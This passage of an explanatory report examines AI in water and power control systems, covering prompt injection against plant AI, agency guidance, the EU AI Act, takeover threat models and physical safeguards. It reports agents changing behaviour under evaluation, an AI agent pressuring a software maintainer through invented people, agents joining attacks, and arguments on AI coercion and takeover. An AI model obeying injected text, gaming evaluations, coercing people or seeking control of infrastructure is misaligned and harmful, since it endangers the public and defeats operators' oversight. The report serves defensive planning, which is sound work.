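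The value of earlier fault detection is harder to measure. AVEVA, which sells fault-detection software, says one early warning saved the American power company Duke Energy more than $34 million. The figure is an estimate of what a breakdown would have cost, and it leaves out the cost of false alarms.

As with nuclear warnings, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose an AI monitors 200 pumps, of which four fail each year, and catches every failure. If it also gives one false alarm per pump per year, only about 2% of its alarms are real. At one false alarm per pump every ten years, the share rises to about 17%. Maintenance alerts are still a fairly safe first use of AI if a false alarm only leads a fitter to inspect a healthy pump. They become less safe if the owner cancels routine inspections because the AI is monitoring the pumps.

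### How an installed AI fails

Wrong data can produce advice that looks sensible. If a tank's level sensor sticks, the AI will plan as if the tank were neither filling nor emptying. Comparing the sensor with other instruments would reveal the fault. If the flow meters record more water entering the tank than leaving it, a flat level reading means something is broken.

Changed conditions cause a slower decline, called drift. An AI that learned a town's demand while a factory was open will overestimate demand after the factory closes. A simple chart of forecast against actual demand would show errors mostly in the same direction, week after week.

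Language models also invent facts. A model asked why a pump stopped might cite an alarm that never sounded, in the same confident tone as a correct answer. If the model has to give the time and source of each reading, operators can look some of them up and catch invented ones, which will have no matching record.

An attacker can give a language model hostile instructions by putting them in material it reads, an attack called prompt injection. The model receives both its legitimate instructions and the material it reads as text, and may confuse the two. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. At a plant, the hostile instructions could be in a contractor's report or a web page. Anyone who can get the AI to read a document can therefore send it instructions, even without a network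 route to the plant, so the inventory of routes into the plant should include the material the AI reads.

One sign of a successful injection might be an action nobody asked for, soon after the AI read something from outside. Staff can link the two only if the log records what the AI read as well as what it did. Even then, the action may look legitimate because a trusted agent took it. In one of the agencies' fictional scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's wide permissions to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The agencies say that controls on what an agent reads can only partly reduce such risks. Limiting what a deceived AI could do is more dependable.

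A compromised supplier could tamper with the model, an update or one of the AI's tools. The clearest sign would be different behaviour after an update when nothing at the plant has changed. An owner can check for this by running each new version on data from past days and comparing its outputs with the old version's. This test can miss a model that behaves well only when tested, and the agencies warn that AI agents may change their behaviour during evaluations.

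Operators may lose skill without anyone noticing while the AI works. If they approve nearly all of its proposals, that could mean that the AI is good or that nobody is checking. To find out which, a supervisor can occasionally insert a bad proposal that the controls would refuse anyway, and count how many operators reject it. A shift without the AI would test whether operators can still run the plant. Many organisations already have limited ability to operate manually. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

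### The principles of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia and Britain, issued joint advice on 3 December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) has four parts:

1. Understand AI. Staff should learn how it fails and how to check it against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own eyes and ears. The owner and suppliers should agree who is responsible for what.
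2. Consider AI use in the OT domain. The owner should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. Suppliers should disclose the AI in their products and let the owner control when its features are on. Ideally, the plant sends data out to the AI, which has no standing connection back in.
3. Establish governance and assurance. Leaders, engineers and security staff should share oversight. They should test the AI away from the live process and set a level of performance below which the plant returns to its non-AI controls.
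4. Embed oversight and failsafes. The owner should list every AI component, log its actions under its own identity, and plan how to bypass or replace it. AI that directly controls equipment needs particular caution, because a problem can escalate before operators notice.

CISA and ASD's ACSC write that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI can be unreliable and invent facts. Safety here means physical safety, so a language model could still summarise alarms or draft a maintenance plan.

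The boundary is not always obvious. Letting a water tower run low in the evening saves money on electricity but leaves less water for fighting fires. People should therefore choose the lowest acceptable level and write it into a fixed program.

### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

Six of the nine agencies later issued the guidance on AI agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They wrote it for IT and refer owners to the December principles for governing AI in OT. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Giving an agent an operator's full powers over a waterworks would go against both recommendations.

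Some of the detailed advice also suits OT. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval. The agent should have no say in this and should be unable to change its own permissions or write to the logs.

Other advice needs adapting for a plant. ASD's ACSC recommends that an agent stop and call a person when it is uncertain. A pump still needs something to control it while the agent waits, so the ordinary control program has to take over. The agencies also put reversibility ahead of efficiency, which is a stricter test in OT than in an office, because staff can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't undo a sewage spill.

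An owner also needs a plan for an agent that misbehaves anyway. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that in October NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices, ranging from preparation to recovery and reporting.

### A decision for a water plant

Suppose a waterworks wants to pump more at night, when electricity is cheaper. As in the earlier tank example, its tower holds 1,000 cubic metres, the town draws 80 cubic metres an hour, and an independent float switch stops the pump at 95% full. Each day, an AI proposes when the pump should run. A fixed program in the PLC keeps the tower between 40% and 90% full, and an operator must approve any change beyond those limits.

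One evening, with the tower 75% full, the AI proposes leaving the pump off for five hours. The town would use 400 cubic metres, and the level would fall to 35%. Unless an operator approves the proposal, the program restarts the pump when the level reaches 40%, after about 4 hours 20 minutes.

| What goes wrong | Fixed program | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI underestimates demand | Restarts the pump at 40% | Need not act | The town keeps its supply |
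| The AI asks to go down to 30% for a repair it has invented | Waits for approval | Can refuse after checking the repair list | Depends on the operator |
| A hidden instruction makes the AI hold the tower at 41% | Allows it | Receives no request | The town has a much smaller reserve |
| The level sensor sticks at 60% while the pump is off | Reads 60% and does nothing | Sees 60% on the screen | The tower is empty after 7.5 hours |
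| An intruder lowers the program's limits | Enforces the wrong limits | Receives no request | The tower can run dry |

An attacker who knows the limits can do harm while staying inside them. The tower holds about five hours' supply at 41% and more than nine hours' at 75%. If a second attack then stopped the pump, staff would have four hours less to respond. A daily chart of the tower's lowest level would show the shrinking reserve, if someone is assigned to check it.

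The program and the operator both miss the stuck sensor because they rely on its reading. The float switch doesn't help, since it only prevents an overflow. The plant needs a separate low-level alarm with its own sensor. It also needs to keep the AI from writing to the program that holds the limits, and to compare that program regularly with a trusted copy.

If the AI sends frequent requests to exceed the limits, a busy operator may start approving them without reviewing them. Frequent requests also suggest that the AI's forecasts or the limits need correcting.

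This plant could avoid connecting the AI to the PLC. An hourly schedule contains only 24 on-or-off values, which an operator can type in within a few minutes. A faster process might not allow manual entry, but for a water tower it removes a route that an attacker or a compromised supplier could use.

The saving may be too small to justify the AI. Moving 300 kilowatt-hours a day to hours when electricity costs 10 pence less per kilowatt-hour would save about £11,000 a year, and an ordinary timer might capture most of that. A sensible owner would install the timer first, then spend a few months comparing its schedule with the AI's proposals without acting on the proposals. The AI would be worth buying only if the extra saving covered the cost of the software, the testing and the operators' time.

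### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will impose duties on some of these systems. It can treat AI as high-risk when the AI is a safety component in managing digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Food production isn't in this category. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the European Commission's draft guidelines, calls the category "a narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

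According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system can count as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if it has another purpose but its failure would create such risks. The Act's recitals give a system that monitors water pressure as an example, and exclude components used only for cyber security.

It is unclear whether the pump scheduler counts as a safety component. The waterworks would buy it to save electricity, but a bad schedule could leave the town without water. Independent limits make that less likely, which weakens the argument for counting the scheduler as one. The owner should take legal advice and record the reasoning in writing.

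The high-risk duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cyber security. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They now apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains. For AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because legislators chose fixed dates.

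A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private company that installs AI in 2026 could therefore run it for years without the Act's duties, unless it writes similar requirements into the purchase contract. A separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities, and many waterworks are public.

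## Judging whether separate failures could add up to takeover

Whether many separate failures could add up to a takeover depends on what the attacker gains from them and whether the operators can regain control of their systems. An attacker who floods a hundred pump houses causes a disaster but does not end up controlling the water supply. The utilities can still send out staff, disconnect the controllers and start repairs.

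### Disruption, coercion and lasting control

| Outcome | What the attacker needs | Nearest known case |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | A physical effect or lost service that lasts long enough to matter | Ukraine's power cuts in 2015, and the attacks on US water utilities in 2026 |
| Coercion | A believable threat, a demand the victim can meet, and access that survives the victim's search | JBS's $11 million ransom payment in 2021 |
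| Lasting control | The ability to run the systems, keep other people out and replace whatever breaks | None |

Coercion means threatening disruption to make somebody comply. It can work without further damage, but the attacker has to contact the victim and convince them. An attacker who switches off one substation as a demonstration makes the threat more believable, but also shows the grid company where to start looking for the intruder.

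Keeping lasting control of infrastructure is much harder than causing separate failures. An attacker would have to keep the grid balanced every second, order water treatment chemicals and get storm damage repaired, while stopping the former operators from walking in and switching to manual operation.

### How failures spread between sectors

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. Electricity is the usual starting point because telecommunications, finance, health care and transport all rely on it, as CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* points out. During the Iberian blackout, people also lost traffic lights, trains, cash machines and internet access, according to DW's *How secure is Germany's critical infrastructure?* (2025).

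Power companies in turn need working phones to direct repair crews. IIASA's *Our infrastructure is much more fragile than we think* adds that when systems are strongly interconnected, a failure can also disable digital monitoring and control. Operators may then be unable to monitor the process when they most need to.

Backups delay a cascade, but they can depend on each other. A hospital might have three days of diesel and plan to order more on the second day. If the fuel depot takes orders only by phone and the local phone masts have eight hours of battery, the hospital has to order within those eight hours or send a driver. An assessor who checked only the hospital's tank would miss its dependence on the phone network.

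Other features limit how far a cascade can go. The continental United States has three independent grids, so a collapse in one need not bring down the others. Germany's high-voltage grid can lose any one significant component and stay within safe limits. Martin Braun, who directs a German energy research institute, said in The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* that deliberate physical attacks could plausibly cause long regional outages. He said a nationwide blackout would be considerably harder to cause, because several failures would have to coincide and the protection systems and operators would have to fail to contain them. He also said that no fixed number of megawatts or substations marks the point of collapse, which depends on which parts fail, whether they fail together, and how the grid is running at the time.

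GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. By its estimate, that would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. A rough check against the 2015 attack in Ukraine supports this. That attack left about 230,000 customers without power for up to six hours, or at most 1.4 million customer-hours. A week without power for 100 million people is nearly 17 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much.

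GovAI found no single technical obstacle to such an attack. The main limit was the capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. That is less reassuring than it would have been a few years ago, because AI agents might supply that coordination. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, though that attack targeted one company and involved no physical equipment.

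### One flaw at many sites

Common-cause failures can make widespread compromise far more likely. Suppose ten utilities each have a 10% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the compromises are independent, the chance that all ten utilities are compromised is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Now suppose all ten use a component with the same flaw, and there is a 2% chance that somebody exploits it everywhere that year. The chance that all ten are compromised is then at least 2%, which is 200 million times as high.

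Each utility's risk can still be 10% in the second case, with 2 percentage points from the shared flaw and about 8 from everything else. An assessor who inspected the utilities one at a time would get the same ten scores in both cases and could easily miss the difference.

Suppose ten utilities all use a component that has a 2% chance of containing a flaw an attacker could use to disable them. If five of them switch to another supplier's component with the same but independent risk, the chance of losing all ten falls from 2% to about 0.04%. But the chance of losing at least five roughly doubles, to 4%, because a flaw in either component is enough. Using two suppliers is still worthwhile if the region can cope with losing five utilities but not ten.

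The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to computers running its software, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but the crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres in many countries. Allianz Commercial (2026), an insurer, cites cost estimates as high as billions of dollars. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under two hours, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them one at a time.

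The outage was accidental and came from an update to a security product. Organisations had let the supplier change their machines automatically, and an attacker who took over such a supplier would be able to do the same. The outage also shows that disruption is not the same as takeover, since crashing millions of computers gave nobody control of them.

Shared software components create similar risks. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American policy institute IAPS, gives the example of Log4j, a free component used in a great many products. A flaw discovered in it in 2021 put millions of systems at risk overnight. IAPS cites data showing that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it overstates the urgency of most flaws.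 But in a 2024 survey of 150 OT organisations, only 15% applied patches at least monthly. IAPS also notes that Anthropic's programme for giving selected companies early access to Mythos Preview appeared to leave out the big makers of industrial controllers.

Sites with completely different equipment can also share a controller in the cloud. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* (2026) explains that a few companies dispatch hundreds of megawatts of grid batteries on behalf of many owners. Anyone with the login for trading a battery's electricity can also control the battery.

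AI could itself become a common cause of failure if many plants install agents built on the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped guide, warns that such agents may fail in correlated ways, though evidence from real deployments is limited.

A flaw shared by several utilities doesn't guarantee the same physical damage at each. Two towns may have the same controller but different pumps, tanks and float switches, so an intruder who gets into both still has to work out what to change in each. The 2% in the example is therefore the chance that all ten utilities lose their controllers to an intruder, and the chance of ten floods would be lower.

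### Access prepared in advance

A patient attacker does not need a shared flaw, because it can break into sites one at a time and wait. The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. It came to light in May 2023, and its targets included the American power grid and water systems, according to The Trumpet's *America's Cyber Insecurity*. China denies involvement.

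Better sources support the broader claim. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, cites that year's American intelligence assessment, which warned that China and Russia both want to secure access to American infrastructure in advance so they have unconventional ways to attack. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, said in March 2026 that hackers had probably already entered infrastructure companies' IT networks and were waiting. He also said that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of the grid.

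This is good evidence that states prepare access across several sectors at once, but weaker evidence that they could use it to control infrastructure, because an attacker inside an office network still needs several more steps to cause a sustained physical effect. This access is more useful for coercion, since a government may hold back in a crisis if it believes its rival could turn off the power.

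MITRE held an exercise in December 2024 at which more than 200 people from 70 organisations worked through a long cyber conflict. MITRE concluded that infrastructure owners need to prepare for disruption lasting weeks to months, rather than for isolated incidents.

GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack on the grid, and that outside an active conflict, fear of retaliation or escalation restrains them. It is unclear whether the same fear would restrain an AI acting on its own. An AI has no cities to lose, but it depends on data centres that a government could shut down.

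### The argument that an AI could take over

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a careful version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It has six premises about what will happen by 2070, each with his own estimate of its probability if the earlier premises are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand how power works and outperform people at important tasks (65%).
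2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that are still attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the flawed systems seek power on a scale that causes more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This leads to nearly all of humanity permanently losing power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

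Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%. This is valid because each probability assumes the earlier premises are true, unlike the success rates from separate AI tests. The probabilities are still one person's judgements, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make an argument with fewer steps and far more confidence. They say that developers can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend, and that an AI much more capable than people would find some way to win. They think we can expect this without knowing how it would win, just as a person can expect to lose to a chess program without predicting its moves. A list of physical safeguards such as float switches won't reassure a reader who accepts this argument, but a reader who doubts it will want to know which physical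 steps the AI would take.

Infrastructure matters mainly to Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, and the fifth requires much more than the fourth. Allianz Commercial reports that the insurance market Lloyd's modelled a hypothetical global cyberattack that would cost $3.5 trillion over five years. If an AI seeking power caused such an attack, the damage would easily satisfy the fourth premise. But people would still own and repair their systems afterwards, so the attack would not bring the fifth premise closer to being true unless the AI had gained something it could keep.

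Bengio and colleagues offer a more practical way to judge a particular AI system. They define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The term has no settled meaning, though. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition clear enough to act on, in either the AI literature or other safety-critical industries. In Bengio and colleagues' account, three things would have to be present:

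- Capability: the AI can avoid oversight, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop it.
- Propensity: it tends to use those abilities against people's intentions, because somebody directs it to or because training gave it the wrong goals.
- Deployment: people put it where it has the opportunity. Here they consider how critical the connected system is, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. Energy grids are one of their examples of a critical environment.

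A February 2026 assessment concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. Part of its evidence is already outdated. It reported that agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, but GPT-6 Astra later worked through the Zero Energy range in runs with a median length of more than 42 hours. Agents have also acted against outsiders without being instructed to. But no published account of those incidents describes an agent that its developer could not switch off, so the evidence on resisting shutdown has changed much less.

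Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch a takeover attempt in time. An infrastructure owner can do little about an AI's capability or propensity, but decides whether it gets access to the plant and what it may change there.

### Objections and replies

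An AI needs electricity, chips and people to maintain both. If it blacked out the grid, its data centres would switch to backup generators within seconds, and those need fuel deliveries. Chips also fail, and making new ones takes specialised factories and suppliers in many countries. This dependence is a good reason to doubt any scenario in which an AI begins by destroying infrastructure. It is a much weaker reason to doubt one in which an AI keeps the power on and threatens selective cuts.

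People who take the risk seriously reply that the AI could get help. It might pay people, deceive them or persuade them that it deserves support. The AISI agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer tried a crude version of this and failed. A power system needs thousands of skilled workers for years, and deceiving that many for that long would be far harder.

Robots might eventually replace the human helpers. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control, though it thinks existing good practice could reduce the risk if people applied it properly. No robot workforce today could keep a grid and a chip factory running unaided, so this is a future possibility, and owners can watch it develop.

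Another objection is that people can take back control of equipment by operating it by hand, as Ukrainian staff did in 2015 and water crews in Minnesota did in 2026. An AI on a distant computer can't physically stop a technician from opening a cabinet and turning a switch. But manual operation works much better for a water tower than for a national grid, few organisations can keep it up for long, and it fails if nobody remembers how to do it.

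Owners could also hand over control themselves. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they can no longer direct the outcome. The objection that breaking a system is different from running it would not apply, because the AI would already be running the system with its owner's permission. But the handover would be slow and visible, and a company that still trains its operators could reverse it.

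Attacks also alert people. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested how much that would help by running the same RAND exercise four times with different groups, including current and former US officials. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers after a fictional attack on vehicles, robots, power and water killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They didn't know who was responsible, and the best responses conflicted, because they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had done it but needed China's help with containment if a rogue AI had.

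The exercise suggests that people would know an attack was happening long before they knew who was behind it. Attributing real attacks has also been slow and disputed, as in Poland and Minnesota. The players thought some steps were worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical systems and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted manual backups and a way to shut down particular machines rather than all of them, and thought the government's present ability to do this was poor. Smith and colleagues wrote the AI's worldwide spread into the scenario, so the exercise can't show that it is possible.

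Together, the objections make a sudden takeover through infrastructure alone look unlikely with present technology. They are much weaker as arguments against coercion, or against disruption that weakens a government while an AI or its users gain power by other means.

### RAND's study of extinction

Extinction is a different outcome from takeover, and a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer examined it in 2025. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

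The team thought nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch every warhead. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause extinction, though secretly producing very powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale could make the planet uninhabitable. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident, but was not impossible.

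To cause human extinction, an AI would need four things: that objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. RAND's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any one were missing. Two of the four directly concern infrastructure, and the last would be the hardest to meet for an AI that still needs repair crews.

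The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, disagreed in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that an AI already in control could order some people to act against others, and that the AI would not need to hurry because people would probably never regain control. This is a fair criticism of treating extinction as a single attack that has to succeed quickly. But the argument starts after the AI has won control, and the objections about power, repairs and manual operation are reasons to doubt that it could.

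The RAND result isn't a reason to dismiss takeover, either, because billions of people could survive one and still be unable to reverse it.

### Forecasts of large outages

In October 2026, after the attack on French supermarkets, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who heads the AI research tool company Elicit, warned that AI-powered attacks could plausibly hit the power grid, financial systems, internet infrastructure or water supplies within a year. He advised people to prepare for two weeks of major disruption. *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*, in Tom's Guide, objects that he presented no evidence for the one-year timeframe and that breaking into one type of refrigeration controller doesn't mean attackers could easily take over a grid. It still recommends keeping basic supplies, because storms cause outages too.

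Stuhlmüller's warning, as reported, is also hard to check. "Plausible" could mean 5% or 50%, and an attack on one small waterworks might count as an attack on water supplies. A testable forecast would specify how many people would lose a service, for how long and by what date.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories know the technology well, but some also sell defences against such attacks and could profit from the warning.

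Precise estimates can be as poorly supported as vague ones. Help Net Security reports on a model that estimates a 92.1% chance of at least one grid-battery attack affecting a million or more people by 2031, falling to 61.4% if operators must meet a security standard and hold quarterly drills. The figures come from 10,000 simulations that use assumed rates of compromise and assume attackers' skill improves by 15% a year. Nothing like the predicted attack has happened yet, so nobody can check these assumptions against experience.

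An earlier forecast did have clear terms. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), a question on the prediction site Metaculus, asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. We can infer little about their skill from that outcome, because a forecast of 10% would also have looked right. A new version of the question would be hard to settle whenever nobody can establish whether the attackers used AI, as in the French case.

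## Choosing and testing protections

The same few measures limit the harm whether the intruder is a criminal, a government or an AI agent, so an owner can choose protections without a forecast of AI takeover. It makes sense to start with measures that keep messages from reaching the controllers and finish with those that repair the damage.

### Seven protections in order

Removing a connection stops every attack that needs it. Joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence agency, advises owners to prepare to disconnect vital OT from all other networks while keeping it running. In its example, a fictional electricity company does this in five stages. The company ends remote access for staff at home, then for staff in the office. Next it cuts all links between its office and control networks, then the less important links between control networks, and finally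 all remaining links. Disconnection is very inconvenient because staff have to travel to sites and software falls behind on updates. People also bring in more files on USB sticks, which can carry malware. Disconnection can stop the plant if the controllers rely on an office computer for logins or the correct time.

If managers only need readings, they can get them through a one-way link called a data diode. It sends data out, often as light along a fibre with no return path, so nobody can send a command back through it. Somebody on site has to make any changes. Diodes need expert installation because many programs wait for an acknowledgement before sending more data, and the diode blocks it. A diode doesn't keep the readings secret, so an intruder in the office could study them, but would need another route to act on them.

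Where commands have to come from outside, the owner can restrict who sends them. Each person gets their own account, remote logins need a second check, and the supplier's access stays off until somebody at the plant turns it on, which can delay an urgent repair at night. These controls fail if an intruder steals a working login, nobody closes an old account, or the device that checks logins has a flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate advises owners to treat any phone company's link as hostile and to encrypt traffic with a dedicated device. It calls virtual networks, which divide shared equipment through software settings, "minimally effective", and warns that an intruder who controls the network's management could undo the division.

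The owner can also limit what an accepted command can do. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend write protection, a setting that makes a PLC refuse changes. Engineers then need an extra step, and perhaps a site visit, for every legitimate change. An intruder may be able to rewrite limits set in software, but not those set by a small pump or a float switch with its own wire. A float can stick, so somebody should lift it every few months to check that the pump stops.

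Monitoring can catch intruders who get past the earlier measures. Warning signs in the NSA advisory include connections from computers that engineers don't use, and changes made at odd hours or without a matching work order. Monitoring mainly requires staff time, since alerts only help if somebody acts on them. It can also miss an intruder whose scripts look like legitimate tools, as the scripts in the advisory did.

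Manual operation keeps the service going when staff can't trust the controls, but it takes a lot of people. Suppose staff start the pump when the tower in the earlier example falls to 40% and stop it at 90%. Filling takes 4 hours 10 minutes, and the town takes 6 hours 15 minutes to draw the level back down, so someone has to operate the switch about every five hours, day and night. Ten such towers would need 46 visits a day, or about 34 hours of work at 45 minutes a visit. Manual operation fails when a valve has seized, the hand switch has been removed, or the only person who knew the procedure has retired.

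To get the plant back to normal after an attack, staff need clean copies of the control programs, settings and device software, stored offline. Copies are cheap to make, but they go out of date whenever an engineer changes a setting. They can also contain the attacker's changes. Malicious code from the 2023 campaign against American controllers was still turning up in 2026, so even last month's backup may not be clean. If staff keep several dated versions, including one from when the plant opened, they can compare them to look for such changes.

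### What a faster attacker changes

AI can shorten the time an attacker spends reading manuals, writing scripts and looking for a way in, but it can't increase a pump's capacity. The tank in the earlier example still takes 3 hours 20 minutes to overflow, however quickly the intruder reached the controller.

AI attacks weaken patching and monitoring most, because both depend on people acting before the attacker does. In Booz Allen's mock factory, one model went from the perimeter to the control systems in just over 16 minutes. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that the fastest run through AISI's Zero Energy range, where nobody was responding to alerts, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If a utility's only IT employee went home at 5 p.m., an attack that started then and moved at that pace could be over by 10.20 p.m.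 At that price, attackers may also find small towns worth targeting.

Login checks hold up better because speed alone doesn't help an attacker much against a strong password and a second check, but AI could find a flaw in the login device sooner. Restoration is vulnerable if the intruder is still in the network and can undo each repair. CISA therefore wants operators to restore systems while those systems are isolated (TechInformed, *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*).

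Physical disconnection from the network, a properly installed data diode and an independent float switch work equally well against fast and slow attackers. A hand switch does too at a single site, but AI could help someone attack many sites on the same night, and a crew that can run three pump houses by hand may not be able to run thirty.

### Designing out the worst harm

Idaho National Laboratory, which carried out the Aurora generator test, has built a method around physical protections, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Its researchers had spent years finding and closing flaws in energy systems, and concluded that nobody could patch them all, according to Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*. They wanted a physical backstop that would prevent or reduce the harm. The method assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into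 the network, then works through four steps:

1. Choose the functions that must not fail, and the events that would do the most harm.
2. Map the equipment, people and suppliers those functions depend on.
3. Work out how an attacker would cause the harm and what they would need to know.
4. Remove or disrupt the attacker's route, preferably by changing the equipment.

Suppose a waterworks decides that its main pipe must never burst. Closing a valve too quickly can send a pressure wave through the pipe and break it. A controller sets the closing speed, and a supplier can reach that controller remotely. The waterworks could protect the supplier's login, but it could also fit a gearbox that physically prevents the valve from closing quickly. An intruder could still shut the valve and cut off the water, but couldn't burst the pipe that way. Stopping a pump suddenly can cause a similar wave, so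 the waterworks also has to look for other ways an intruder could burst the pipe.

The method can greatly narrow the problem. A large gas company wanted to know how an attacker could cut the flow enough to affect power stations. The laboratory's team studied thousands of miles of pipeline and reduced the threat to a few compressor stations and digital devices that needed better protection. By July 2025, its researchers had carried out more than 35 training and security projects with major utilities and military sites. Oberhaus, writing for the laboratory, calls the first trial, at Florida Power and Light, a success, but does not measure how much harm the method has prevented. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly its engineering, which an owner can check independently.

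A small utility probably can't follow the whole method, which Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1 4 Reference Document* (2023) calls "a considerable undertaking". The laboratory offers free training, though participants pay for their own travel (*Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering*). Peterson (2021), in *Consequence and INL's CCE*, suggests a two-sentence version, in which a utility identifies the high-consequence events a cyberattack could cause and then looks for a way to deal with them. An operator and an engineer could start on that in an afternoon.

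### A plan for a small water utility

A hypothetical utility serves 2,000 homes from one tower and has three operators and one IT employee. It can spare about 20 working days this year. The table gives illustrative estimates of how much of the expected harm from attacks each measure would prevent by itself. Effort includes contractors' time.

| Rank | Measure | Harm prevented | Effort | Harm prevented per day of effort |
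|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take controllers off the internet and keep the supplier's login off between visits | 60% | 3 days | 20 points |
| 2 | Make clean copies and practise restoring them | 20% | 2 days | 10 points |
| 3 | Write instructions for manual operation and practise it | 40% | 5 days | 8 points |
| 4 | Fit independent high and low level switches and an alarm | 30% | 6 days | 5 points |
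| 5 | Monitor the control network continuously | 20% | 40 days | 0.5 points |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the measures overlap. If each one removes its share of the remaining harm, the first four leave 40% × 80% × 60% × 70%, or about 13%, of the original harm after 16 days' work. Monitoring would then take another 40 days' work and prevent less than 3 points of the original harm. If a shared regional service cut the utility's own effort to two days, monitoring would initially score 10 points a day, the same as clean copies.

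This year's attackers reached controllers from the internet and mostly locked staff out, which supports putting disconnection first and taking manual operation seriously. The ranking of protections would be different for a utility whose controllers are already offline.

The ranking also treats all harm as interchangeable, unlike consequence-driven engineering. If an attacker could poison customers through an oversized dosing pump, the utility should replace the pump before taking any of the measures in the table, even if such an attack is very unlikely.

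### Testing the plan

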